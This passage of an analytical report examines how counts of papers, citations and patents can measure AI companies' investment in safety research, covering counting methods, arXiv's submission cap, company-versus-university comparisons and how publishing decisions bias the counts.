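| Lead organisation only, if the company led the work | 1 |

Author-weighted counting is usually the best of these methods for estimating safety investment, because it comes closest to reflecting how much staff time each organization contributed. It still gives every author equal credit, regardless of how much work each did. It also ignores computing power, so a credit of 0.2 may be far too low if the company supplied the chips for an expensive experiment.

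Full counting can produce a false trend when companies collaborate more. Suppose a company's staff write ten safety papers a year on their own, then switch to joint projects and appear on 50 a year, each with one company author and four academics. The full count rises from 10 to 50, while the author-weighted count stays at 10. Yamauchi and Katsurai found such a shift at the two conferences they studied, where the share of joint papers rose from about 2018 to 2020 or 2021 and then declined.

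Counting only the lead organisation avoids this inflation, but the tracker's compilers then have to judge which organisation led each paper. They were deliberately lenient towards organisations that are not companies. They listed Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as the lead on some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored, and did not do the same for Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Mila may therefore rank above Google DeepMind, with 46 papers to 42, only because of this leniency.

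### Weighting by citations

Some analysts weight papers by citations, as others do with patents. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, and Ahmed and colleagues correct for this by dividing each paper's citations by its age:

*w* = *c* ÷ (*current year* − *publication year* + 1)

The correction is incomplete because citations do not arrive at a steady rate. Other researchers need time to read a paper, do their own work and publish it. If a typical paper gets no citations in its first calendar year, 10 in its second and 20 in each later year, its weight changes as follows.

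| Calendar year since publication | Total citations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | 5 |
| Third | 30 | 10 |
| Fifth | 70 | 14 |

The same paper counts as 0 at first and 14 four years later. A company's weighted total will therefore barely change when it has just doubled its safety research, and may still look strong two years after it stops. A chart of weighted papers by publication year will tend to slope down at the end even if the amount of research has not changed.

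Weighting papers by citations can also undervalue a company's work because of where it publishes. Anthropic's interpretability researchers post papers on transformer-circuits.pub and put some on arXiv too. In a comment on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former member of the team noted that some of the arXiv copies have almost no citations. An analyst who looked up only those copies would give the papers almost no weight. Plain counts are therefore the better starting point for estimating investment, as they were for patents.

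### Choosing a denominator

Between 2019 and 2026, the number of safety papers in the tracker grew 111-fold, while their share of all accepted papers grew 25-fold. The share grew less because the conferences accepted more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019.

Dividing a company's safety papers by all safety papers gives its share of the field. Google DeepMind's 107 papers are nearly 5 percent of the tracker's total, but a very large company can reach that share while devoting little of its research to safety. Dividing by the company's own AI papers shows how much it emphasises safety. Ahmed and colleagues do this by comparing each organisation's responsible AI papers with its conventional AI papers. They leave out papers unrelated to AI because counting them would make a company with large chemistry or hardware laboratories look less committed.

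A company's share of the field can fall while its output grows. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 (56 percent) were linked to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the compilers could retrieve (16 percent). These organisations' output rose thirtyfold, but their share fell because so many other researchers had entered the field. For the same reason, the overall rise from 0.3 to 8.3 percent is not evidence that any particular company invests more in safety.

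### When papers become cheaper to produce

All these methods depend on a paper representing about the same amount of work from one year to the next. AI tools now help researchers analyse data, write code and draft text, so the same team can produce more papers. Researchers can also split one study into several papers, a practice known as salami publishing.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced arXiv's response. Monthly submissions to the server roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris also reports a sharp increase in submissions per author, which suggests that the growth does not come only from new researchers. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about dense papers written by AI.

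Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter two new papers per calendar month and no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, points out that rejected papers use up the allowance too. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the limit, but one month is too short to tell.

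If AI tools let a safety team of constant size write twice as many papers as it did two years ago, its company's count will double with no new investment. Using safety's share of the company's papers instead corrects for this only if the tools speed up every kind of research equally. Avasthi reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled, although part of that difference must reflect people moving into AI. Within a company, safety studies that need only text and code may multiply faster than studies that need months of model training.

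The cap can lower a company's paper count or delay part of it. A company with ten employees who take turns submitting can still post 20 papers a month, but one that leaves all its submissions to a single person can now post only two. That company may delay papers, combine several results into one paper or publish on its own website. A count based on arXiv would then show a decline from October 2026 even though the company's research had not changed.

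Earlier rules caused similar breaks in the counts. In late 2025 arXiv began requiring peer review before it would accept review articles and position papers in computer science, which kept some papers about safety policy and research priorities off the site. Gault reports that in January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and that in May it announced year-long bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. An analyst using arXiv should mark these dates on the chart and avoid reading a trend across them.

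arXiv's rules don't affect counts of conference papers, but those counts still rise as papers become easier to produce. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have kept accepting between 20 and 30 percent of submissions, so when researchers submit twice as many papers, the conferences accept roughly twice as many.

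## What counts of company safety papers show

Most companies that publish AI research have published nothing peer-reviewed on responsible AI. Ahmed and colleagues studied a sample of 1,771 patent-holding companies and found that 519 had published at least one AI paper between 2010 and 2022. Only 34.5 percent of these, about 179 companies, published anything on responsible AI, and only some of those published five or more papers on it.

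Some of the other 340 companies may still have studied the subject, because many companies publish too little for a minor research interest to show up. If responsible AI makes up 2 percent of a company's research and the company publishes only ten AI papers in the whole period, it has an 82 percent chance of publishing none on responsible AI. The 34.5 percent therefore depends partly on how many companies in the sample publish little. Comparing a company's responsible AI papers with its other AI papers gives a better idea of its priorities.

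### Companies compared with universities

Ahmed and colleagues compared the 100 companies that published the most AI papers to 100 American universities that lead in computer science. They plotted each organisation's responsible AI papers against its conventional AI papers and fitted a line to each group. The companies' line was flatter, so a company typically published less on responsible AI than a university with the same amount of conventional AI research. The gap remained when they weighted papers by citations. It appeared in both conference papers and journal articles, but was larger in journals. They give no overall percentage for either group, so their result is better evidence of the direction of the gap than of its size.

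The typical large company had a lower rate than universities. But IBM, Google and Microsoft, the three companies in the sample that published the most AI papers, had rates similar to those of elite universities.

Between 2018 and 2022, companies had an author on 20 to 23 percent of the papers at three conferences devoted to responsible AI, with no clear trend. Over the same years, their share at ten leading AI conferences rose from 29 to 37 percent. Ahmed and colleagues found much the same when they weighted papers by author, so the contrast does not come from counting a paper in full whenever it had a company author. In a broader sample of 36,022 papers containing responsible AI keywords, companies had an author on roughly 15 percent or less each year.

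The number of companies at each conference is weaker evidence. More than 250 companies had papers at each of the ten AI conferences, compared with 33, 28 and six at the three responsible AI conferences. But the ten published 63,526 papers in those years and the three published 851, which left room for far fewer companies at the smaller conferences, whatever their interest in the subject.

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). With the help of a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 as research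 on safety and reliability. After dividing the credit for joint papers by author, they counted 255 safety papers from the companies and 438 from the universities.

Safety papers make up about 17 percent of companies' generative AI papers and 12 percent of universities'. Strauss and colleagues list 1,272 company papers and 3,140 university papers under "All Generative AI", but these totals leave out the safety papers. Adding them back gives 1,527 and 3,578, which match the totals elsewhere in the paper. Using the listed totals would raise safety's share to 20 percent for companies and 14 percent for universities, and would overstate the companies' lead.

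### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two comparisons differ in almost every choice that an analyst has to make.

| | Ahmed and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2010 to 2022 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| Companies | The 100 with the most AI papers | Five developers of AI models |
| Universities | 100 | Six |
| Publications | Peer-reviewed papers | Papers, preprints and some company posts |
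| Subject | Responsible AI | Safety and reliability |
| Measured against | Conventional AI papers | All generative AI papers |
| Group with the higher share | Universities | Companies |

The choice of companies explains much of the disagreement. Google and Microsoft account for 1,338 of the 1,527 company papers (88 percent) in Strauss and colleagues' data. The 100 companies that Ahmed and colleagues compared with universities include Nokia, Exxon Mobil, Halliburton and the State Grid Corporation of China. DeepMind ranks 37th on their list, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears. Since Google and Microsoft published on responsible AI about as often as elite universities did, keeping only the companies that both teams studied would probably close most of the gap. It would not put the companies ahead, so the choice of companies cannot fully explain the disagreement.

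The two studies' definitions can explain the rest of the difference. Ahmed and colleagues trained their classifier on 930 examples of responsible AI papers, 738 of them from the three responsible AI conferences. The examples of other research included papers from general machine learning conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS. A paper on training a chatbot with human feedback looks more like the second group, so the classifier would probably have counted it as conventional AI. Strauss and colleagues count such a paper as safety research. Their definition covers privacy, security, performance testing and alignment as well as ethics and bias, and for them alignment includes making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless".

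Their own data support this explanation. Companies' safety papers are mostly about alignment and testing, while universities do most of the research on ethics and bias. Both teams therefore find universities ahead on the topic closest to responsible AI, and the companies' lead comes from topics that the earlier classifier would mostly have missed.

That lead amounts to only 68 papers. The companies had 255 safety papers, and would have had 187 if safety had made up the same share of their papers as it did of the universities'. Reclassifying 68 company papers on alignment or testing as ordinary product research would erase the lead if the universities' count stayed the same. In practice, a stricter definition of safety would exclude some university papers too, so more than 68 company papers would have to be reclassified.

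Each team also searched for papers in a way that favoured the group it found ahead. Ahmed and colleagues started from everything the 100 universities had published, about 5.3 million papers, including work by philosophers, lawyers and economists. Strauss and colleagues kept only papers with a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. A philosopher's article on the ethics of facial recognition would raise a university's share in Ahmed's comparison but would not appear in Strauss's.

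Some of the university papers may not be about AI at all. When Ahmed and colleagues grouped the responsible AI papers by topic, the top words in one group were "poverty", "inequality", "income" and "economic". This suggests that the classifier accepted some ordinary social science, which universities publish far more often than companies. The classifier found 10,408 responsible AI papers written only by university authors. If it wrongly accepted just one in every 1,000 of the universities' papers, those errors would make up half of that total. The keyword check might not catch them, because its list includes general terms such as "justice", "equity" and "climate change". The check with a language model, which also found universities ahead, is more reassuring.

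Strauss and colleagues' search was biased in the companies' favour. OpenAlex, the public database they used, contained no papers from Anthropic, so they added publications from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, and safety papers from those two companies that Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) had collected for *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They did not search the universities' websites in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI account for only 126 of the 1,527 company papers, but these could decide how the companies compare with the universities. If more than about two-thirds of the 126 concern safety, the combined safety share for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta is below the universities' 12 percent.

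The difference in period is the least convincing explanation on its own. Up to 2022, companies' share of responsible AI papers stayed flat while their share of conventional AI papers rose, and Ahmed and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2023 papers from one responsible AI conference. Companies might still have overtaken universities after 2022, when generative AI became a large business. If so, they probably did it through alignment and testing, so the change over time would matter mainly because of the broader definition. Applying both definitions to the same organisations' papers from 2020 to 2022, the years that the samples share, would test this directly, but neither team did so.

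The two results are therefore compatible. Most large companies with AI research published less on the ethics and social effects of AI than universities did, but a few developers of the most capable models published at least as much as leading universities on a wider range of safety topics. Research on some of those topics also improves the developers' products. Only the second result is very relevant to safety investment at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it leaves out their unpublished research.

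### What companies' safety papers are about

Companies publish most on the safety topics closest to their products. Ahmed and colleagues compared the abstracts of 391 responsible AI papers written only by company authors with those of 10,408 written only by university authors. Company papers more often covered explainability, model accuracy and algorithmic fairness. University papers more often covered moral questions, accountability and AI's effects on society, and they mentioned human rights and the environment more often.

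A small set of papers might cover fewer topics by chance, so the researchers repeated the comparison with only 400 university papers and got consistent results. The trend over time is less clear. They write in the main text that companies' topics became more concentrated, but the chart they cite, which covers only the three responsible AI conferences, shows company papers on four topics in 2018 and seven by 2022. University papers covered eight topics in 2018 and later all ten.

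Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to eight areas of risk that arise once a model is released and in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. The universities had 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies, but nearly six times as many that matched on medicine and more than six times as many on misinformation. The companies came closest to the universities on accuracy, with 24 papers to 28. That category covers false statements and coding errors, which make a product worse for paying customers.

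These percentages are probably too low, because the word lists were short. For medicine, the researchers searched only for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so they could easily miss a paper about diagnosing patients. The evidence that companies neglect real use more than universities do is mixed. The team used two AI models to examine the papers on testing and estimated that only 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with models in use, with about the same proportion for companies and universities.

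Delaney and colleagues give a more detailed picture of frontier safety, though it is now more than two years old. They looked for technical research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, published from January 2022 to July 2024. They included papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked for one of the companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the approach that fitted it best.

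| Approach | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, including where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal workings into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
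| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce models' attempts to gain power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe by construction, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge or skills from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Create misbehaving models to study | 1 |
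| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| Control | Limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 0 |

Of the 80 papers, 50 are about human feedback or interpretability. Delaney and colleagues attribute this partly to three commercial incentives: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and a more useful product. Training on human feedback serves all three. Companies have less incentive to work on power-seeking, because curbing a model's pursuit of goals could also make it less useful as an agent.

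The largest category, human feedback, is also the hardest to separate from product development. Excluding its 31 papers from an estimate of safety investment would leave 49. A narrower cut would keep the work on supervising models whose answers people cannot easily check and drop the work that mainly improves current chatbots. Delaney and colleagues' totals cannot be divided this way because they put both kinds of work in one category.

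An empty row in the table does not prove that a company did no work on the subject. Publishing robustness research may help attackers, for example, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies do more of this research than the ten papers suggest. They also assigned each paper to a single approach, so a paper that tested a control method but dealt mainly with evaluations would appear only under evaluations.

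*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a summary from IAPS, the think tank that published the work, gives 61 papers in eight approaches. The full report gives 80 in nine, for the same period and the same three companies. The smaller total comes from an earlier version, in which a programming error excluded some papers on arXiv. The researchers corrected the error in September 2024, so 80 is the figure to use. The correction raised the total by 31 percent and added papers to an approach that had seemed to have none, although the companies' research had not changed.

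### Comparing Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Counts are less reliable for ranking individual companies, because companies publish differently. For example, Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although their corrected total is 19. Taken at face value, 12 of 17 would mean that Anthropic published more than twice as much interpretability research as Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

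In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the research, Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy said the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He listed three papers, two blog posts and two further papers that would qualify under a broad definition. If all seven were missing, adding them to the 17 already counted would cut Anthropic's share from 71 to 50 percent.

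Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website. The team had also let each company decide what counted as a paper. Anthropic's website listed its "Circuits Updates", a series of short research notes, as papers, so the team included them. The team left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable. A company that calls more of its work "papers" will therefore score higher for the same research.

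Stein-Perlman calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. The larger problem for estimating investment is that a research note written in a week counts as much as a project that took a team a year.

Counting citations does not solve the problem, because the totals depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. But they noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. OpenAI's total for all its generative AI research was 17,709, so including the paper would have raised it by almost three-quarters.

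In a more recent comparison, from January 2026, an analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which started in 2023. The analyst used a Gemini model to classify each by title as safety, capabilities or other, then estimated how safety's share had changed at each company. The share had fallen clearly at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. On these figures, Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-minded of the three would come more from its output around 2023 than from its recent work.

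The numbers are too small to support much comparison between years or companies. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The companies' 90 percent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the differences between companies could easily be due to chance.

The three lists also differ in what they include. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which work to feature on a company blog, while Google DeepMind's index is closer to a full record of its papers. That index includes a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models, which lowers safety's share. Suppose 40 of the 233 papers were about safety and 100 of the others were about subjects such as biology or weather forecasting. Safety would make up 17 percent of the whole index, but 30 percent if those 100 papers were excluded.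 Only the second figure would be comparable with that of a company that works on little besides language models.

The evidence for Anthropic's decline also has a specific gap, because the analyst did not search alignment.anthropic.com, a separate website where the company publishes much of its alignment research. A reader used Claude to list 15 posts that appeared only there. They include tests of models' honesty, an evaluation exercise with OpenAI and follow-up work on model organisms. Delaney and colleagues had found only one paper on model organisms up to July 2024.

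Leaving out Anthropic's alignment website could make the company's safety research appear to decline even if it were growing. Suppose the main website carried 30 research posts in a year, ten of them on safety, and the alignment website carried another 15, all on safety. Safety's share would be 33 percent counting only the main website and 56 percent counting both. If the company had published everything on the main website a few years earlier, a count of that site alone could show safety's share falling simply because alignment posts had moved to the new one. The analyst accepted the criticism and planned a second version that would include the alignment website.

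## How decisions about publishing distort the counts

If a count misses some of a company's safety research because it leaves out one of the company's websites, the analyst can add the website, but research that the company never releases is harder to account for. A company's publication rate, the share of its completed research that it makes public, can differ between fields. A company that publishes most of its safety work and little of its capabilities work will look far more devoted to safety than it is.

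### The publication-rate formula

Suppose a company has *S* safety researchers and *C* capabilities researchers, and each completes the same number of results a year. The company publishes a fraction *p* of its safety results and a fraction *q* of its capabilities results. Its safety papers are then proportional to *S* × *p* and its capabilities papers to *C* × *q*, so:

safety papers ÷ capabilities papers = (*S* ÷ *C*) × (*p* ÷ *q*)

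The left-hand side is the published odds of safety to capabilities work, and *S* ÷ *C* is the true odds. The published odds therefore equal the true odds times the ratio of the two publication rates.

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of whom work on safety, and each completes one result a year. If the company publishes 60 percent of its safety work and 10 percent of its capabilities work, it produces 12 safety papers and 8 capabilities papers. Safety then makes up 60 percent of the papers but only 20 percent of the effort. If the company halves its capabilities publication rate to 5 percent, it publishes 4 capabilities papers, and safety's share of the papers rises to 75 percent even though the number of safety researchers hasn't changed.

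The table gives the result for the same company under these and other policies.

| Safety work published | Capabilities work published | Safety's share of papers | Safety's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| 30% | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 30% | 8% | 20% |

Halving both rates, as between the second and fourth rows, does not change the share. In the last row, the company publishes capabilities work more readily than safety work, so its papers understate its safety effort.

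An analyst who sees only the papers has to work backwards from them to estimate effort. If 60 percent of a company's papers concern safety, safety's share of the effort is 60 percent only if the company publishes safety and capabilities work at the same rate. The share is 43 percent if the company publishes safety work at twice the rate of capabilities work, 20 percent at six times the rate, and 11 percent at twelve times. As with patents, the analyst also has to correct for any difference in how many results safety researchers and their colleagues complete per person.

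Trends are ambiguous in the same way. If safety's share of papers rises from 60 to 75 percent, the ratio of safety papers to capabilities papers doubles, from 1.5 to 3. If the publication rates stayed at 60 and 10 percent, the ratio of safety work to capabilities work also doubled, and safety's share of the effort grew from 20 to 33 percent. But the same rise in safety's share of papers could occur if the company only became more secretive about capabilities. The number of safety papers can help distinguish the two cases. It stays at 12 if only secrecy increased, but rises to 20 if the company moved researchers into safety.

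### What outsiders can still recover

One reader of the January 2026 count of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's output argued that the important measure is the share of research on frontier language models that concerns safety. The reader doubted that public data could reveal this share, because companies publish little of their research on these models. The analyst, who had never worked at an AI company, had expected them to publish at least their successful results after about six months. The reader replied that leading companies rarely share research that improves their most capable models, though practice varies and many companies still publish commercially useful safety work.

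If the reader is right, *q* is close to zero, and safety's share of the papers is both too high and very unstable. Suppose the company in the example publishes 2 percent of its capabilities work, or one or two papers a year. Safety would then make up 88 percent of its papers. If it published 4 percent, safety's share would be 79 percent, so one or two extra capabilities papers would look like a retreat from safety.

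The objection is weaker against a plain count of safety papers, which does not depend on how much capabilities research a company hides. The count also sets a minimum, since a company with 12 safety papers must have done at least 12 pieces of safety research. However, it does not show what share of the company's research is on safety.

Ranking companies by their safety papers also works only if they publish similar shares of their safety research, which is doubtful when they work on different topics. Delaney and colleagues, who suspect that companies hold back robustness research, consider interpretability work relatively unproblematic to publish. Suppose every company publishes 80 percent of its interpretability work and 20 percent of its robustness work. Company A has 15 researchers on interpretability and 5 on robustness, and company B has the reverse. If each researcher completes one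 result a year, A publishes 13 papers and B publishes 7, although their safety teams are the same size.

Comparing one topic at a time avoids this error. A has 12 interpretability papers to B's 4, and B has 3 robustness papers to A's 1, which matches the three-to-one differences in staff. But an analyst still can't add paper counts across topics without knowing the publication rates. At the rates in this example, the 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers that Delaney and colleagues found would represent about 24 and 50 completed projects, so robustness would be the larger field despite having fewer papers.

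Delaying papers distorts the counts less than never publishing them, because the delayed papers eventually appear. Suppose the company with 12 safety papers and 8 capabilities papers a year starts holding every new capabilities paper for six months. In the first year only half the usual capabilities papers appear, so safety's share rises from 60 to 75 percent. The next year it returns to 60 percent. The first year's counts would look the same if the company had started publishing half as many capabilities papers, so an analyst needs at least one more year of data to distinguish the two.

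In a growing company, some of the distortion lasts. If all research doubles every year, papers held for six months come from a time when the laboratory was about 30 percent smaller, and safety's share of the papers would settle at about 68 percent instead of 60. Dating papers by when the research took place would correct this, and the AI models tested in a paper can roughly indicate that date. The latest years of the count will be incomplete, as they are for granted patents, and research that the company never releases will still be missing.

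### Changes in publication policy

Trends in the counts would still be usable if the bias were steady, so it matters whether companies change their publishing policies. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* describes a large change. For about a decade, technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could continue to publish. After the release of ChatGPT intensified the race to commercialise AI, the leading companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

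The most detailed account is an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the new policies included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Three former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or expose weaknesses in its Gemini model. DeepMind defended the changes, saying it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

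The effect on a count depends on which papers the rules hold back. If these are mostly capabilities papers, safety's share of DeepMind's published work will rise with no change in effort, which could explain the slight rise in the January 2026 count. But the rules may hold back safety research too, since a study that exposes a weakness in Gemini could well be safety research. The analyst behind that count also mentioned safety researchers at DeepMind who seemed to have more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This evidence is second-hand, but it suggests that publication rates may have fallen for both safety and capabilities papers, in which case safety's share could have moved either way.

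Scientific applications of AI also complicate the counts. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a start-up that makes AI software for scientists, doubted that DeepMind would release work like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, so readily under the new rules. The reader who objected to the January 2026 count thought, on the contrary, that companies are still willing to publish scientific work while they hide research on language models. If so, science will make up a growing share of DeepMind's published papers, and safety's share could fall even if it is rising within the hidden language-model research.

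Evidence from conferences is harder to interpret. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI venues has fallen by 14 percent since 2020, and suggests that large technology companies may be moving to their own channels. But the number of industry-funded papers could still have risen, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted more than three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Companies could fund nearly three times as many papers as before and still see their share fall by 14 percent.

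Published papers have meanwhile become more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. They found that the proportion of empirical papers with openly available code rose from 13 percent in 2014 to 69 percent in 2024. Companies could still be becoming more secretive, because the sample contains only published research. If they stopped submitting papers whose code they wanted to protect, the proportion with open code would rise.

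### Why companies publish

Publishing lets competitors learn from a company's research, so economists have asked why companies do it. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) reviews the usual answer, that scientists want to publish. Publishing helps their careers, many of them value contributing to science, and some accept lower pay for the freedom to publish. Managers would prefer to limit disclosure, so a company's publication policy results from a bargain with its researchers.

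*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (2013) models this bargain with four possible outcomes: secrecy, a patent, a paper, or both a patent and a paper. In the model, patents and papers can be complementary. If a company chooses secrecy more often, its patents and papers may therefore fall together, and anyone using one count to check the other will seem to have confirmation that its research has shrunk.

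Companies and researchers bargain over publication, so publication rates can change with the job market. A company competing for safety researchers may let them publish more, and its count will rise before the new recruits have done any work. Internal rewards also affect how much researchers publish. Shvadron quotes a former Google Brain employee who claimed that the company for some time tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work. Dropping such a rule would weaken the incentive to write papers even if research budgets stayed the same.

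Shvadron's own study concerns another benefit of publishing, which is that the company can use what outsiders find when they build on its work. In 1986 two IBM researchers discovered a material that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. IBM cited their paper in 16 patents, worth an estimated $146 million to the company. Another 563 IBM patents, associated with a further $1.9 billion, cited later research by outsiders that built on the paper. Not all of that value came from publishing the discovery, but the example shows how much of the benefit can come through outsiders' research.

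The wider data cover listed American companies from 1990 to 2012. Companies' own patents cited only 7 percent of their papers directly, but cited another 33 percent indirectly, through outsiders' follow-on research. Promising discoveries attract both academic interest and company money, so Shvadron needed a way to isolate the effect of this outside research on what companies did. Shvadron used the fact that journals group papers into issues more or less at random. Papers that shared an issue with prominent authors got more attention and so more follow-on research. Companies whose papers benefited in this way later invested more in science, patented more successfully and kept more of their researchers.

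The last result is surprising, because publishing also advertises a company's researchers to rival employers. Shvadron suggests that follow-on research makes the researchers more productive and shows managers which ones do good work. Publication can therefore cause investment as well as indicate it. A safety team that is no longer allowed to publish loses this outside evidence of its quality and may find its budget harder to defend. The benefits were larger in emerging fields, which is a reason to expect them in AI safety, although the data end before the current AI industry formed.

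Publishing also affects how other companies and investors behave. According to a summary by the business school IESE of research by Stefano Baruffaldi, Markus Simeth and David Wehrheim, disclosure can help a company attract scientists, build an academic reputation, commercialise its technology and raise its share price. Papers may also help set standards. A study of supply chains found that suppliers were more likely to adopt AI when their customers had published AI research, but found no such association for patents. A company that wants others to adopt its safety test therefore has a reason to describe it publicly, even if it keeps its other research private.

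Regulators are another audience. Ahmed, Polidoro and Das (2026) study them in *Scientific publications as proactive regulatory strategy*, a working paper based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Ahmed and Polidoro had earlier studied the same question using difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups of companies changed when an event affected one group more than the other. They found that companies' ability to deal with governments played an important part in the decision to do responsible AI research.

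That result supports a regulatory motive, but it doesn't show how the companies responded. They may have started new research or published more of the research they already had. Either would raise a count of papers, but only new research would be an increase in safety investment.

Ahmed and colleagues also cite the 2026 working paper for the claim that companies' responsible AI papers may serve regulatory or reputational purposes more than product development. The evidence is that patents rarely cite these papers. This is suggestive at best, because a company can use responsible AI research in its products without patenting anything. IBM, for example, released its tools for measuring and reducing bias as open-source software. A company that publishes to please a regulator can also do real research and use it.

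Most of these motives favour publishing safety papers over capabilities papers. A safety paper can improve a company's standing with regulators, customers and future employees, and it usually reveals less to rivals. So *p* probably exceeds *q* at most leading developers, which would mean that safety's share of their papers overstates its share of their effort.

### Safety research that companies withhold

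Some safety research is harder to publish than ordinary research, which biases the counts in the opposite direction. Delaney and colleagues note that attackers and foreign governments might learn from it, with consequences for national security. A company that concentrates on defending its models against misuse could therefore have a large safety budget but publish few papers.

Companies may also keep safety research secret for commercial reasons, since they may not want competitors to have a method that makes models more useful as well as safer. This motive may be weaker than it looks, because the reader who objected to the January 2026 count thought that many companies are still good about publishing commercially useful safety work. It could grow stronger if customers start to choose AI systems for their reliability, because companies would then gain more from keeping safety research that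 improves reliability secret.

Withholding embarrassing results is more troubling. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites a *Financial Times* report in which researchers said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Companies do sometimes publish findings about one another's models, as Anthropic did after its evaluation exercise with OpenAI.

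When publication depends on what researchers find, the number of papers can change even if the company runs the same number of tests every year. Suppose a company carries out 20 safety tests a year and publishes 80 percent of the reassuring results and 20 percent of the alarming ones. If half the results are reassuring, it publishes 10 papers. If its models improve and 15 of the 20 results are reassuring, it publishes 13. An analyst counting papers would see a 30 percent rise in safety research, although the company did the same amount of testing. If its models became more dangerous and its tests found more problems, it would publish fewer papers and seem to be cutting back on safety.

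Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives may stop companies from publicising findings that could hurt a product's sales or invite regulation, and from thoroughly researching some of the problems that could produce such findings. A company that studies how its chatbot affects lonely users and hides the results has paid for safety research, but its publication record on the subject is as empty as that of a company that never studied it. Outsiders can seldom fill the gap with their own studies, because the companies hold the records of users' conversations and safety incidents.

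Much work goes unpublished for mundane reasons. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers may not want to go through the process of writing a paper. A team that tests a new model every few weeks may record its results in an internal document and move on to the next model. Such routine testing is probably published less often than long research projects, so a company that moves staff from research into testing before each release could publish fewer safety papers while spending just as much on safety.

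## Patents on AI safety

Because patents are public, they could reveal safety research that never became a paper. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) treats patent filings as an indication of where companies are directing their research. It reports that American applications for patents on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, rose 40 percent in 2025. Tracking safety research this way is harder, because an analyst has to work out which patents concern safety and which company paid for the research behind them.

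### From filing to grant

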